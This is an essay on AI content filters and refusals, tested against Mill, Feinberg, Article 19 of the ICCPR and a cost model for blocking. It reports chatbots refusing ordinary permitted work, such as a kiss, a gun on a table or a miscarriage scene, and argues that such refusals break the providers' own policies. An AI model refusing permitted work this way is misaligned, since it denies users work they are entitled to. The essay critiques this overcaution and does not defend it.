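The researchers recommend clearer policies in one place, specific feedback, a list of banned terms, and warnings instead of blocks where possible. Publishing the banned terms would also help people evade the filter. Warnings have less of a drawback for adult fiction than for scams, because a scammer will ignore a warning, while a reader who is unsure about an explicit scene can use it to decide whether to continue.

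Complaints about ChatGPT became more specific in the autumn of 2025. In *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a thread on the company's community forum, one user reported that ChatGPT had deleted a scene in which characters discussed a miscarriage. The user, who had had five, found the deletion deeply offensive. Another wanted a gun in a thriller for atmosphere and said GPT-5 would include it only as a plastic toy. A user who ran a ghostwriting business said the filters blocked scenes of grief and intimacy in clients' work.

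When ChatGPT would not let two characters kiss, one person in the thread deleted the story and asked for a new one about a couple in Paris who "share a passionate kiss". ChatGPT wrote it in detail, so there was evidently no general ban on kissing. Something earlier in the first story may have triggered the refusal, but with only one attempt at each story, the difference could also have been chance.

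The thread's title is only half right. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a kiss isn't erotica and a gun on a table isn't extreme gore. If users described these refusals accurately, the refusals violated OpenAI's own policy, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Explicit sex is different because the policy restricted it. Users who wanted it were asking OpenAI to change the rule or to keep Altman's promise.

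Some users couldn't tell which complaint they had. One asked what counted as erotica after getting a ChatGPT reply stating that it would never allow explicit content again. Chatbots are unreliable sources on their makers' plans, but the question was fair because the rule doesn't define the word. A user in another 2025 thread, *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, reported getting fully explicit content with no flags.

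### Five kinds of objection

"Unwanted" can describe the wishes of at least five parties. Each would show up in different evidence and calls for a different response.

| Who objects | Evidence that would show it | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The user who asked | The user stops, regrets it later, or does worse over time than similar people without access | Limits the user can set, warnings, breaks |
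| Someone who did not ask | Explicit text in reply to ordinary requests, or minors reaching it | Off unless an adult turns it on, with an age check |
| The deployer | Its instructions to the model, or what it tells its customers | A setting the deployer controls |
| The provider | Lawsuits, contracts, lost customers, investors' objections | Leaving it out of the product and saying why |
| Third parties or the state | An identifiable victim, or a law that covers the content | A ban on that content for every user |

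The case in the first row can arise because people don't always know in advance what they want. The piece *OpenAI’s NSFW policy* says that models with no limits make for a poor experience, because it is easy "to overstep your own boundaries and get hurt". A user could deal with this by telling the model at the start which subjects to avoid. Attachment is harder to deal with, because someone who depends on a chatbot may be the last to notice. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it would study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on adult mode.

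That research may not settle the question for fiction. The advisers' fears apply mainly to people who spend every evening in a sexual relationship with a chatbot character, which is quite different from a novelist asking for one sex scene. If OpenAI found that erotic companionship harmed people, it could restrict that and still let its chatbot write the novelist's scene, though users might disguise companionship as fiction writing.

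Keeping erotica off by default largely protects users who never asked for it. An adult who wants help with a recipe is no more likely to see erotica because another adult has turned it on. Minors are the difficult case, and a provider has to weigh the harm of mistakenly letting them in against the number of adults it shuts out. The Next Web reports that several American states have passed or proposed laws requiring age checks before a site shows adult material. These laws give providers a reason to check ages but still allow them to serve adults who pass.

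A deployer's wishes are the easiest to find out and can be the easiest to respect. OpenAI generally favours giving developers "broad latitude", but its rule on erotica is an exception. Scene One's *Content Filter Policy for AI Writing Assistant* shows how such a restriction affects a deployer. Scene One, a writing app, accepts nearly all kinds of story, with exceptions such as writing that actively harms real people. But its AI assistant has to follow the rules of an outside provider, which could cut off the app's access. Scene One tells customers that these limits are "hard to pin down" and will change from time to time, and that writers of romance and erotica will notice them most.

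Third parties have the strongest claim when the content involves them. OPB's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how to ‘responsibly’ make AI erotica* (2024) reports that OpenAI's suggestion that it might allow erotica troubled some observers because people had recently been using AI tools to make fake pornography. The victims of those pictures are real and didn't consent. In a note in the Model Spec, OpenAI promises a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn even if it allows erotica, which is the right distinction. Explicit stories about real, named people fall somewhere between erotica and deepfakes, since they can humiliate their subjects without deceiving anyone.

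The Model Spec's exception for text supplied by users helps to show whose objection is behind the ban. If a user pastes in an explicit scene, the model can translate it or correct its grammar, as long as it adds no new sensitive material. OpenAI's reason is that the user already has the content, so processing it adds little risk. But the user reads explicit words whether the model translates the scene or writes it, so a rule meant only to protect adult readers from those words would treat the two almost the same. The distinction makes more sense if OpenAI doesn't want to be the author of explicit material.

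### Liability and the language of safety

Some critics argue that AI companies present protection from liability as protection of users. If a company releases a model and publishes enough detail for others to copy it, anything dangerous the model can do will soon be available elsewhere, whatever filter the company puts on its own product. These critics say that a company that really feared the danger would have withheld the model, and that the filter mainly ensures that somebody else's copy is to blame when something goes wrong.

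The critics also worry that people who are refused something trivial on "safety" grounds may take the word less seriously when researchers use it about weapons or loss of control over AI. They would prefer companies to admit they fear being sued, which users may find less insulting than being told that a company knows what is good for them.

There are good replies to this. Past censors were often wrong, but that doesn't show that a particular filter is wrong, and critics should explain what people lose when a model won't write slurs or threats. People had tricked an early bot built on GPT-3 into threatening others, so abuse was a real risk. The supposed deception may fool few people, since hardly anyone thinks an image generator is safe just because it refuses to draw something violent. Blocking a machine's words also seems less serious than blocking a person's, though this reply is weaker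 for fiction, because a writer who uses a chatbot to draft a scene is trying to express something of their own.

The first part of the critics' argument also depends on others being able to copy the model. It has less force against a company that keeps its methods secret, at least until competitors catch up.

OpenAI has been fairly open about its own interests. One of the three objectives in the 2024 draft was to "reflect well on OpenAI". The 2025 version replaced this with protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" so that it can keep its "license to operate". But most users will never read the long document that contains these reasons. The approved reply to the request for a train story says that the model can't write explicit content and gives no reason.

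OpenAI's motives for shelving adult mode were probably mixed. It publicly cited effects on users, while its investors reportedly objected because of the risk to its reputation. In March 2026, the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. If those allegations are correct, protecting users better could also reduce its legal risk. However, the company could want to block a harmless story solely because it would look bad in a newspaper.

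A provider may still be entitled to refuse that story. A cookbook publisher can turn down an erotic novel without proving that erotica is harmful, and an AI company can claim a similar freedom to decide what it sells. In a related argument, OpenAI trusts that developers who are too strict with users "will be less competitive in an open market". OpenAI faces the same pressure. One of the forum users had already moved to AI Dungeon, a storytelling service, and preferred it.

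This freedom lets a company leave erotica out of its product without evidence, but the company does need evidence if it says that erotica would harm the person asking. The argument from competition also works only if customers can see the restriction and leave. Scene One's customers chose a writing app that welcomes their stories, but the limits they run into come from a company they may never have heard of.

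## What has to be shown before an output is restricted

When a chatbot declines to write a scene, the user usually has to argue for it, by rephrasing the request or explaining that the characters are adults or that the story is fiction. Philosophers of liberty and human rights lawyers mostly put the burden on whoever wants to restrict. They assume that people may say and read what they like unless there is a good reason to prevent it, though they disagree about which reasons are good enough. They also wrote mainly about governments and criminal law, so their tests need some adapting to fit a company that sells access to a language model.

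### Harm to other people

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force or pressure against a person only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, physical or moral, does not justify it, though others may still reason or plead with them. On this view, a provider can warn a reader that a story is explicit, but it must identify someone other than the reader who would be hurt before withholding it.

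Mill gave little weight to people's dislike of what others think or enjoy. He wrote that someone offended by an opinion has no claim equal to that of the person who holds it, just as a thief's wish to take a purse is not equal to the owner's wish to keep it. He made an exception for indecent acts in public.

Mill also argued that restricting sellers restricts their customers. In his view, American states that banned the sale of alcohol restricted drinkers, because a state might as well forbid people to drink wine as make it impossible to buy. A rule about what a model may write likewise restricts the person who wanted to read it. But Mill was writing about laws that closed every wine shop. If only one shop doesn't stock wine, its customers can try another, so his argument applies to an AI provider only to the extent that its users lack alternatives.

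Mill thought people may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Once warned, he may cross, unless he is a child or unable to think clearly. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, turned this into a general test in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*. He argued that the state may protect a person from their own choice only when the choice is substantially involuntary, or while the state finds out whether it is. He presumed that a wish to die is involuntary until somebody shows otherwise. His argument supports caution when a user in crisis asks about ways to die, but it doesn't support refusing to write a sex scene for a calm adult.

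### Offence and the closed book

Feinberg thought that harm alone could not explain some laws that nearly everyone accepts, such as those against public nudity. He therefore added an offence principle, which *Rethinking the Offense Principle* (Simester and von Hirsch, 2002) quotes and criticises. Under this principle, serious offence to other people is a good reason for a criminal ban if the ban would probably work and is probably necessary. Stronger reasons can override it, so lawmakers must weigh how intense and widespread the offence is, and how easily people can avoid it, against the importance of the conduct to the person doing it, their chances of doing it elsewhere, and its value to society.

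In *Hard Cases*, an earlier text, Feinberg sets two conditions for restricting something because it offends people. Almost anyone picked at random from the whole nation would have to be offended, whatever their sect, race, age or sex. They would also have to be unable to avoid the offence without unreasonable effort. Passengers can escape a naked man at the front of a bus only by getting off, but a book on a shelf is easy to avoid. Feinberg argues that the book won't offend anyone, because only people who want it will open it. He accepts protecting children as the only ground for suppressing it, and he thinks shops can do that by restricting sales, as they do with cigarettes and whiskey.

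A private chat is much closer to the book than to the bus. Some people may still be upset just to know that a stranger is reading such a story. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) quotes Feinberg's reply that those who would punish conduct nobody else sees must rely on either the offence principle or legal moralism, the view that the law may enforce morality for its own sake. If they choose the offence principle, they have to show that the distress people feel at the mere thought of what a stranger is reading outweighs what the reader would lose.

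Feinberg's principle protects minorities less well, because he did not ask whether people have good reasons to be offended. If nearly everyone takes intense offence at conduct of little value, he wrote, "prohibition seems reasonable even when the protected sensibilities are not". Simester and von Hirsch object that this lets a majority ban whatever it dislikes. A man who can't stand bright orange ties has suffered no wrong when a stranger wears one. They would require that the offended person also be wronged, for example by a deliberate insult, or by a couple having sex on the grass beside someone reading a newspaper.

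Simpson (2018) adds in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* that rules against offence can make people quicker to take offence. If this also happens with chatbots, a provider that removes whatever users complain about could receive more complaints.

### The tests in Article 19(3)

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a treaty that binds the states that have joined it. Article 19 protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information and ideas, and its third paragraph sets the conditions for restricting that freedom. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) interprets those conditions. Under that interpretation, the right covers even deeply offensive expression, and restrictions must remain the exception. The last column of the table below applies the conditions to AI providers by analogy.

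| Test | What a state has to show | How a provider could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | A public rule, precise enough for people to know what it forbids | A ban on "erotica" that never defines the word |
| Legitimate aim | Protection of other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals | A block that only spares the company embarrassment |
| Necessity | No way to achieve the aim without restricting expression | Refusing romance to everyone when a children's setting would do |
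| Proportionality | The least intrusive measure that works, with a cost in keeping with the interest it protects | Closing an account over one ambiguous prompt |

Two of the Committee's cases show how it applies the necessity test. It rejected a ban on commercial advertising in one language because the government had other ways to protect the language the ban was meant to help. But it accepted a school district's transfer of a teacher to a job outside the classroom after the teacher had published hostile material about a religious community. The transfer protected children of that faith.

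The Committee also requires the state to describe "the precise nature of the threat" and show a direct and immediate connection between it and the expression. It protects political criticism especially strongly and has expressed concern about laws against insulting monarchs. A government would therefore struggle to defend a ban on the flyers about Thailand's king that several models declined to write.

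Article 19 is less strict than Mill in one respect, since it accepts protecting public morals as a reason to restrict expression. The Committee narrows this by requiring that such restrictions not come from a single moral or religious tradition and not discriminate.

Trained refusals fit the legality test badly because often nobody has written down the exact rule. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their rules for 45 categories of harm and then tested their behaviour. All four stated the same type of rule, such as always refusing or refusing with exceptions, in only five categories. The models often complied with requests they had said they would always refuse. The most consistent model, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave no usable rule for 13 categories. These are older models, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, also sorted the rules into types. Still, users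 evidently can't learn a provider's limits by asking its chatbot.

### How the tests reach companies

The Covenant does not bind companies, but the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set a "global standard of expected conduct" for every business, whatever its size. Under the principles, companies should avoid infringing human rights, including those in the Covenant, and should address harm they are involved in, even where national law requires less. This responsibility is separate from legal liability, which depends on national law. A user who meets an unjustified refusal can therefore say that the provider fell short of an international standard, but can't sue under it.

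Under the principles, a company should also identify the people its products may affect, consult them, act on what it learns, and be able to "know and show" that it respects their rights. It should look for risks to those people as well as to itself, and pay special attention to groups that are already marginalised. It should judge the severity of an impact by its scale, its scope and whether anyone can undo it. Since these duties cover all human rights, a provider can fail to meet them by letting its model help a stalker or by refusing to write a lawful story.

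*"That Violates My Policies"*, a report by the think tank The Future of Free Speech (2025), assessed eight providers against Article 19. It found that their rules on hate speech and disinformation were generally vague and that the companies rarely tested them for necessity or proportionality. The models were often more open than the rules. Mistral's model scored 15.2 out of 16 for answering lawful but controversial prompts, while the company's terms and policies scored 4 out of 16. Users have little assurance that such a model will stay open, because the company could restrict it without breaking any promise.

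The Future of Free Speech campaigns for free expression, and its scoring reflects that. But it acknowledges limits to its method, including that nobody has settled how Article 19 should apply to chatbots, whose conversations, unlike social media posts, are private and go back and forth.

### Why a provider might owe less

Unlike a state, a company can't imprison anyone, and it has some freedom to choose what it sells. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of AI alignment methods for censorship, notes that the US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering AI companies to censor, but may partly protect companies that restrict content themselves. Restrictions in a narrow product also need little defence, since nobody loses much when an airline's customer service bot won't discuss abortion.

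But Mill also applied his principle to social pressure, which he thought could be worse than many kinds of political oppression because it "leaves fewer means of escape". One company's refusal is much easier to escape. As people depend more on a general-purpose assistant for reading, writing and looking things up, the comparison becomes more apt, and the provider owes them a stronger justification for refusing.

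Providers can also answer that dissatisfied users may go elsewhere. Mill relied on the same freedom to keep goods cheap and well made. The argument has some force here because models differ. In the Oversight Board's test, Grok 4 Fast wrote every protest flyer that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write.

Market concentration weakens this reply. If three providers each wrongly refuse 10% of harmless requests, independently of one another, only one request in 1,000 will be refused by all three. If the three products run on the same model with the same filter, that figure could be as high as one in ten, and switching may not help at all. Some people can't switch in any case, such as a pupil whose school has approved a single chatbot. The Human Rights Committee asks states to prevent private media groups from becoming so dominant that they reduce the diversity of sources and views. It wrote this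 about the media in 2011, but the same concern applies to a few companies whose models are used in thousands of products.

Another reply is that a model's output may not be anyone's speech, since the model has no opinions in the ordinary sense and its provider didn't write the sentence. Lawyers have not settled this. *Speech without a Speaker* (2025) examines whether constitutions protect such output, and *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) describes a significant debate over the First Amendment, the free speech clause of the US constitution. But a reader can have a right even where there is no speaker. Article 19 protects seeking and receiving information as well as imparting it, and Mill's objection to alcohol bans concerned the buyer's freedom. The user is often a speaker too, as when someone asks for a protest flyer to hand out as their own message.

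Finally, some harms, such as someone using a model to build a weapon, are too grave for a provider to wait for proof. Mill argued that people may act to prevent a crime before it happens. He also warned that governments abuse prevention more easily than punishment, because almost anything people do could make some crime easier. Chemistry lessons, maps and crime novels, for example, could all help someone commit a crime. So a provider may restrict an output before it has proof, but it should still say how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

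### Weighing two kinds of mistake

A simple rule shows how likely harm must be to justify blocking a request. Let p be the probability that answering the request would cause harm, C the loss from blocking a harmless request, and M the loss from answering a harmful one (a miss). Correct decisions count as zero loss.

If the provider blocks the request, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it answers, the expected cost is p × M. Blocking is cheaper when

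p × M > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + M) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + M)

With C = 1 and M = 4, the provider should block when the probability of harm is above 1/5. With M = 99, the cut-off falls to 1/100, so the provider should block a type of request even if 98 in every 100 are harmless.

In the formula, p is the chance that somebody gets hurt, which no moderation service measures. A fictional murder scene can score 0.9 for violence even though it has almost no chance of injuring anyone. A provider that used classifier scores as p would block far too much fiction.

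The rule also doesn't settle disagreements about values. Suppose two people agree that 5% of certain requests would lead to harm. One thinks a miss is 4 times as bad as a wrongful block and would allow the requests. The other thinks it is 99 times as bad and would block them. They have to argue about how much harm each mistake does, and to whom. A provider is not a neutral judge of this, because a miss can bring it lawsuits and bad press, while a wrongful block mostly harms the user. This is one reason the Guiding Principles ask companies to look beyond the risks to themselves.

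A provider that excuses its refusals by saying users can go elsewhere has to count two effects. C falls because a novelist can get the scene from another model, but blocking also prevents less harm because an attacker can use another model too. If blocking prevents only a tenth of the harm, an M of 99 counts as 9.9 and the cut-off rises from 0.01 to about 0.09. If C also falls to a tenth of its value, the cut-off returns to 0.01.

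So far the provider could only block or answer. Suppose it can also give a warning or a partial answer, which costs a harmless user 0.1 and prevents half of the harm. With a 25% probability of harm, the expected costs are:

| Response | M = 4 | M = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in full | 1.00 | 24.75 |
| Warn or answer in part | 0.575 | 12.45 |
| Block | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When M is 4, the simple rule is to block, because 0.25 is above 0.2, but the milder response has a lower expected loss than either alternative. When M is 99, stopping half of the harm isn't nearly enough. Article 19's requirement to use the least intrusive measure that works is based on the same comparison.

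An average can also hide a group whose requests are wrongly restricted. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 requests for romantic stories, answering 250 of them would do harm, and M is 4. The overall probability of harm, 0.25, favours blocking them all. But 100 of the requests are for stories about gay couples, and answering only 5 of those would do harm. Blocking these 100 would refuse 95 harmless requests, while answering them would do harm equivalent to 20 such refusals. The provider would do better to treat this group separately, but it can only discover this by breaking down its figures by group.

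Even with separate figures, the rule minimises total harm no matter who bears it, so it could allow a filter whose mistakes fall repeatedly on the same small group. The ban on discrimination in Article 19 therefore has to limit the rule rather than be one more quantity weighed within it.

### A kiss and a weapon

Suppose an adult asks for a story in which two fictional men kiss, no more explicitly than in a family film. Nobody gets hurt, so Mill would find no ground for refusing. Anyone who dislikes such stories can avoid this one more easily than a book in a shop, since it appears only on the screen of the person who asked for it. The universality condition isn't met either, because many people wouldn't be offended, though that depends on time and place. Feinberg listed "homosexual billboards in Times Square" among sights that people could not reasonably avoid. Simester and von Hirsch require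 a wrong, which protects the story more firmly because that requirement doesn't depend on how many people approve of gay couples.

A refusal would also fail most of the Article 19 tests. OpenAI's definition of sexual content does not cover an ordinary kiss, so users would have had no notice of the rule. Public morals could serve as the aim only if the objection came from more than one tradition and applied equally to a man and a woman. Comparing the expected harms leads to the same conclusion. Even if one such story in 1,000 caused harm, blocking would make sense only if that harm were more than 999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

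The answer would change if the two men were real and named, because they would have interests of their own. An app for small children could leave out kissing, provided it did so for every couple. In a country that bans such stories, a provider may have to choose between obeying and leaving, but the ban is no reason to refuse the same story elsewhere.

Suppose someone asks for working instructions for a weapon that could kill many people. The potential victims are outside the conversation and haven't agreed to the risk. Preventing their deaths is plainly a legitimate aim, and a provider can announce the ban without publishing anything dangerous.

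The difficulty is that most people who ask may be students, novelists or simply curious. Mill faced a similar problem with poisons, which people also bought for useful purposes. He was willing to require a warning label, or a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poison expensive for honest buyers and sometimes impossible to get.

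A provider could copy the register by giving vetted laboratories answers that it withholds from everyone else. For the general public, a register is too weak because it only makes a poisoner easier to catch afterwards. By then the attack could already have killed thousands, and the attacker may not care about being caught. A label would only confirm that the instructions are dangerous. The milder measures therefore fail for this request, and a refusal passes the necessity test.

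The Committee's demand for a direct and immediate connection is harder to meet, because the provider usually knows nothing about the person asking. It can instead look at the instructions in the output. The connection is fairly direct if they would take an untrained person past a step that normally stops people, and weak if they only repeat what is in any library. A provider can test this by comparing how far people get with and without the model.

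The size of a possible harm does not justify blocking every related output. If failing to block a harmful output were a million times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the provider would block any output whose chance of causing harm was above about one in a million. Detailed instructions could easily exceed that threshold, but an answer to "What is protein?", a question that Claude Fable 5's filter once caught, almost certainly would not. If the provider treats the harm as infinitely bad, the threshold falls to zero and it has to refuse every question with any conceivable connection to a weapon. It therefore has to settle on a finite figure, however uncomfortable that is.

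### What a sufficient justification would state

A provider that restricts a category of content should be able to state what harm it expects, who would suffer it, what evidence there is that the content would contribute to it, and why a milder measure would fail. One published statement per category would be enough, with a short version for each user who is refused.

For the weapon, a provider might state that the harm is mass death and that the people at risk are outside the conversation. It might cite trials in which untrained people got further with the model than without it. (This result is invented, and a provider without one would have to say what it was relying on instead.) It might add that warnings would not stop an attacker and that vetted laboratories can apply for access. For the kiss, the provider could not name anyone who would be harmed.

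Current policies leave much of this out. Calvet-Bademunt, who also worked on the think tank's 2025 report, compared eight leading providers' public rules on misinformation and disinformation as they stood on 21 January 2026. Recurring faults included vague prohibitions, unclear explanations of how the harm would occur, and little discussion of less restrictive alternatives.

Providers have a fair reason to keep details of their detection methods private, since explaining exactly how a filter works can help people get round it. That reason doesn't justify withholding what the harm is, who is at risk or, in most cases, the general nature of the evidence.

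The evidence also goes out of date. The Guiding Principles call for new assessments at regular intervals, including before a product launch or a major change in policy. A test on one model may understate how much its successor can help an attacker. And if a restriction was justified because a filter could not tell a chemistry lesson from a recipe for poison, it loses that justification once the filter can tell them apart.

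## Who should set the limits: companies, communities, users or the public

A provider that publishes good reasons for a restriction has still made the decision alone. Attempts to shift part of that decision away from providers have involved affected communities, individual users and random samples of the public. Whoever decides, the limits can fail some of the people they affect. People within a group disagree, a majority can outvote a small group, and a setting that suits one user doesn't protect other people whom the output hurts.

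### What companies let others change

Google gives deployers more control than most of the policies described so far. Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for businesses that run Gemini models on its cloud platform (once called Vertex AI), lists four adjustable categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. For each category, a deployer can block content rated low and above, medium and above, or high only, or turn the filter off. On recent models, the filters are off unless the deployer turns them on.

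These settings change how much the filter blocks but not what a category means. In one of the guide's examples, a developer sets all four categories to the strictest level, tells Gemini to be as mean as possible, and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter blocks the answer as harassment. Google defines harassment as abuse of another individual, and the universe is not an individual, although the blocked answer may also have insulted a person. Both of its harassment ratings were medium, so the developer could let it through by blocking only high ratings, but that would also let through medium-rated abuse of real people.

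Turning a filter off doesn't remove the refusals Google trained into the model. Gemini 3 Pro refused many of the Oversight Board's requests for protest flyers even though the Board had switched off the cloud filters. Google also limits who may use a setting that returns the scores without automatically blocking content. A forum that wanted to apply its own rules to Google's scores would need that setting, because "off" returns no scores.

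Deployers can't switch off the filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. This is reasonable, since the people these filters protect are outside the conversation and have no say in a deployer's settings. Companies that host other companies' models can add fixed filters too. Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier that checks images sent to Anthropic's models for suspected child abuse, so deployers on that platform have to meet both Google's and Anthropic's requirements.

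Someone whose harmless request is blocked has few options. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to its separate service for developers, shows a sample error message that ends "Please modify your input and retry." It explains how to change a threshold but describes no way to appeal. The University of Chicago researchers found the same gap at most of the companies they studied.

An appeal that takes a week doesn't help much in the middle of a chat, but it could still correct how the rule is applied to everyone who asks later. In the self-harm example at the start, a filter wrongly flagged about 10,000 prompts in a million. If one in 100 of those users appealed, reviewers would have 100 cases, probably enough to notice that the filter kept reacting to the word "gay". But they would still judge the cases by the company's definition, so these appeals can't fix a rule that is itself bad.

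### What affected communities notice

Queer in AI, an organisation of queer researchers, has twice asked people at AI conferences how companies should look for harms to queer users. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop in 2025 at which 16 queer participants split into four groups. Each group examined one type of system: a mental health chatbot for queer youth, a chatbot funded by targeted advertising, a filter for sexually explicit images on social media, or the labelling work behind such filters. They had 30 minutes to list harms and trace each one to a stage of development, from defining the problem to evaluating the finished system.

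The group with the image filter decided that defining the problem was the most important stage. They asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose norms the definition reflected. They observed that creators who can't see the definition learn to censor themselves. They also wanted a way to report wrong flags and get a timely answer.

Four people reached this conclusion in half an hour, using a worksheet with guiding questions such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?" Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the worksheet may have steered the groups towards similar findings. They also note that the participants all had backgrounds in AI and don't represent queer people in general, and that no group without community members audited the same systems for comparison.

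OpenAI's changing definitions of violence support the conclusion better, because improving a classifier cannot settle whether a sober war report should count as violent.

*Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier workshop, held in 2022, where nine teams discussed bias bounties, in which a company invites the public to find biased outputs and scores the findings with its own rubric. One team asked whose interests the company was optimising for, "The majority? Specific groups?" The worry is justified, because a company that ranks problems by the number of people affected will rank a small group's problems low. Dennler and colleagues conclude that communities should own the bounties. Only two of the nine teams discussed ownership, incentives and responsibilities, so this recommendation draws heavily on the researchers' own views.

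Community ownership would stop outsiders from outvoting queer people, but some queer people could still outvote others. Annotators from the same community barely agreed on which slurs their members had reclaimed. In the 2025 workshop, the group discussing the mental health chatbot listed serious dangers but accepted that the benefits might outweigh them for a young person with no safe access to a therapist. Another young person in the same position might disagree. Whoever chooses the panel's members also has much of the power that the panel was meant to take from the company.

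Communities are much better placed to find errors than to make final decisions. A drag performer, for example, can explain why a filter was wrong to flag a joke without having to speak for all drag performers.

### GLAAD's two demands

Advocacy groups often speak for a community, although its members don't elect them. In June 2026 the American group GLAAD published *Build for Everyone*, which sums up its position on filters as "Moderate hate, not identity". GLAAD wants companies to keep up with new slurs and coded phrases, stop suppressing legitimate LGBTQ expression, and have trained people make the final decision where there is potential harm. In a survey that GLAAD cites, 71% of LGBTQ adults in the United States worried about AI bias in moderation, and 65% hoped that better moderation tools would protect them.

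The company can meet both demands by making the filter better at telling abuse from ordinary speech, but not just by moving the threshold.

GLAAD's evidence is uneven. On wrongful removals, it relies largely on a 2024 article by the journalist Sophia Chen and gives no error rates. On hateful output, it cites a UNESCO study in which Meta's Llama 2 wrote negative content about gay people in about 70% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-2 in about 60%, and a report that the companion chatbot Replika had called for killing gay people and other minorities. In GLAAD's own test in April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 was asked about "unwanted same-sex attraction" and listed conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation, among the approaches that some people explore. GLAAD published one reply, which shows that Llama 4 could give this answer but not how often it did.

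*Gay Group Has A Problem With Your AI*, published by the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, charges that GLAAD wants companies to censor homophobic speech while leaving gay expression alone, and that GLAAD objects when chatbots relay information it considers homophobic. The article points out that GPT-2 dates from 2019 and that the UNESCO study itself shows vast improvements before ChatGPT's release in 2022. It adds that the Replika quotation comes from anonymous Reddit posts that leave out what the user had typed.

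These criticisms are fair, and GLAAD hurt its case by describing the UNESCO results as findings about "2024-era models". The criticisms weaken the claim that today's models readily write hatred, but they don't affect the Llama 4 test, which the article doesn't discuss, or the separate evidence that filters overreact to words such as "gay".

The article also quotes GLAAD's chief executive, Sarah Kate Ellis, who wrote that "Neutrality is no longer an option." In her letter, this sentence introduces an appeal to build safe products deliberately, so it is weak evidence of a wish to silence anyone. An earlier dispute is stronger evidence. JURIST's *Advocacy group says major social media platforms failing LGBTQ+ users* reports that GLAAD condemned Meta as "dangerous and dehumanizing" for allowing harmful rhetoric "under the guise of political or religious expression". If some of what Meta allowed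 was sincere religious teaching, GLAAD was asking for the removal of opinions.

What each side needs to prove depends on the statement. The examples below are invented.

| Statement | What GLAAD would have to show | What its critics would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A slur that a stranger aims at a gay user | Filters miss such abuse at a measurable rate | A rule against it also catches lawful opinion |
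| "Conversion therapy can make you straight" | The claim is false, people act on it, and a correction isn't enough | Sound medical evidence supports it |
| "My faith teaches that marriage is between a man and a woman" | The statement does harm beyond offence, and no milder measure would prevent it | GLAAD's rules would remove it, or filters already do |

GLAAD has a strong case on the facts of conversion therapy, which all the major American medical and mental health organisations have condemned. But a chatbot can still explain what the practice is, who promotes it and why doctors reject it, which informs the user better than a refusal would. GLAAD has a much weaker case on the religious statement, which a gay reader may find hurtful but which doesn't threaten anyone or misstate a fact.

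Both sides could learn from a joint experiment in which each chooses half of the people who label a few hundred religious objections and a few hundred abusive posts. They would then run these statements through a filter and count the objections it wrongly flags and the abusive posts it misses. The statements the labellers disagree on would show how much of the dispute is about values rather than accuracy.

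### Letting each user choose

People who can't agree on one limit could each have their own. Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024), in *Recourse for Reclamation*, tested this with a two-threshold filter that used Perspective to score phrases in a chatbot's reply. The filter showed the reply if the highest score was below 0.35 and blocked it if that score was 0.7 or more. Between those scores, the user saw the flagged phrases and the categories they probably fell into, and could decide whether to read the reply and whether to filter similar ones in future.

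The researchers recruited 30 volunteers at Google DeepMind and analysed the results from 27, after three failed an attention check. Each volunteer had two conversations about identity with the language model Chinchilla, one with the adjustable filter and one with a fixed filter that blocked everything from 0.35 upwards. A blocked reply became "I don't know."

| Measure | Fixed filter | Adjustable filter |
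|---|---|---|
| Times the filter triggered per conversation | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 58.9 | 66.8 |

Volunteers who could choose whether to read a reply always asked to see it, and 68% of the time they agreed to adjust the filter for later messages. Yet they were less likely to say that the chatbot let them modify its responses than when they had no control. The choice doesn't help someone who wants a different reply, and Chien and colleagues suggest that it raised expectations the chatbot then failed to meet.

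The adjustable filter may have scored higher on usability because it showed people more, rather than because it gave them a choice. Some volunteers found the constant "I don't know" frustrating. A third conversation with a fixed threshold of 0.7 would have shown whether people valued the control or just wanted a looser filter. The volunteers came from groups interested in responsible AI, so they may have been unusually curious about what the filter was hiding.

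The design handles reclaimed slurs poorly, even though they inspired it. Perspective could easily score an affectionate use of a taboo slur above 0.7, and users have no choice about content above that score. The warning also repeats the slur, so people who never want to see one still do. A saved list of approved slurs could also reveal that a user is gay. Chien and colleagues describe users' choices as a new source of data for reducing bias, whereas GLAAD wants companies to collect and infer as little as possible about sexual orientation. Keeping the list on the user's device would satisfy both much better than sending it to the company.

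Personal settings handle disagreement within a group well, since two gay men can make opposite choices about the same word and neither imposes his choice on the other. They work less well once content leaves the chat. A person whose settings allow threats can generate one and send it to someone who never agreed to receive it. A filter may hide the message from the recipient, but a victim's filter cannot stop other people from sharing a fake nude picture of them. A user's choice should therefore cover only what that user reads, and a limit that users cannot override should protect everyone else.

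### Asking a sample of the public

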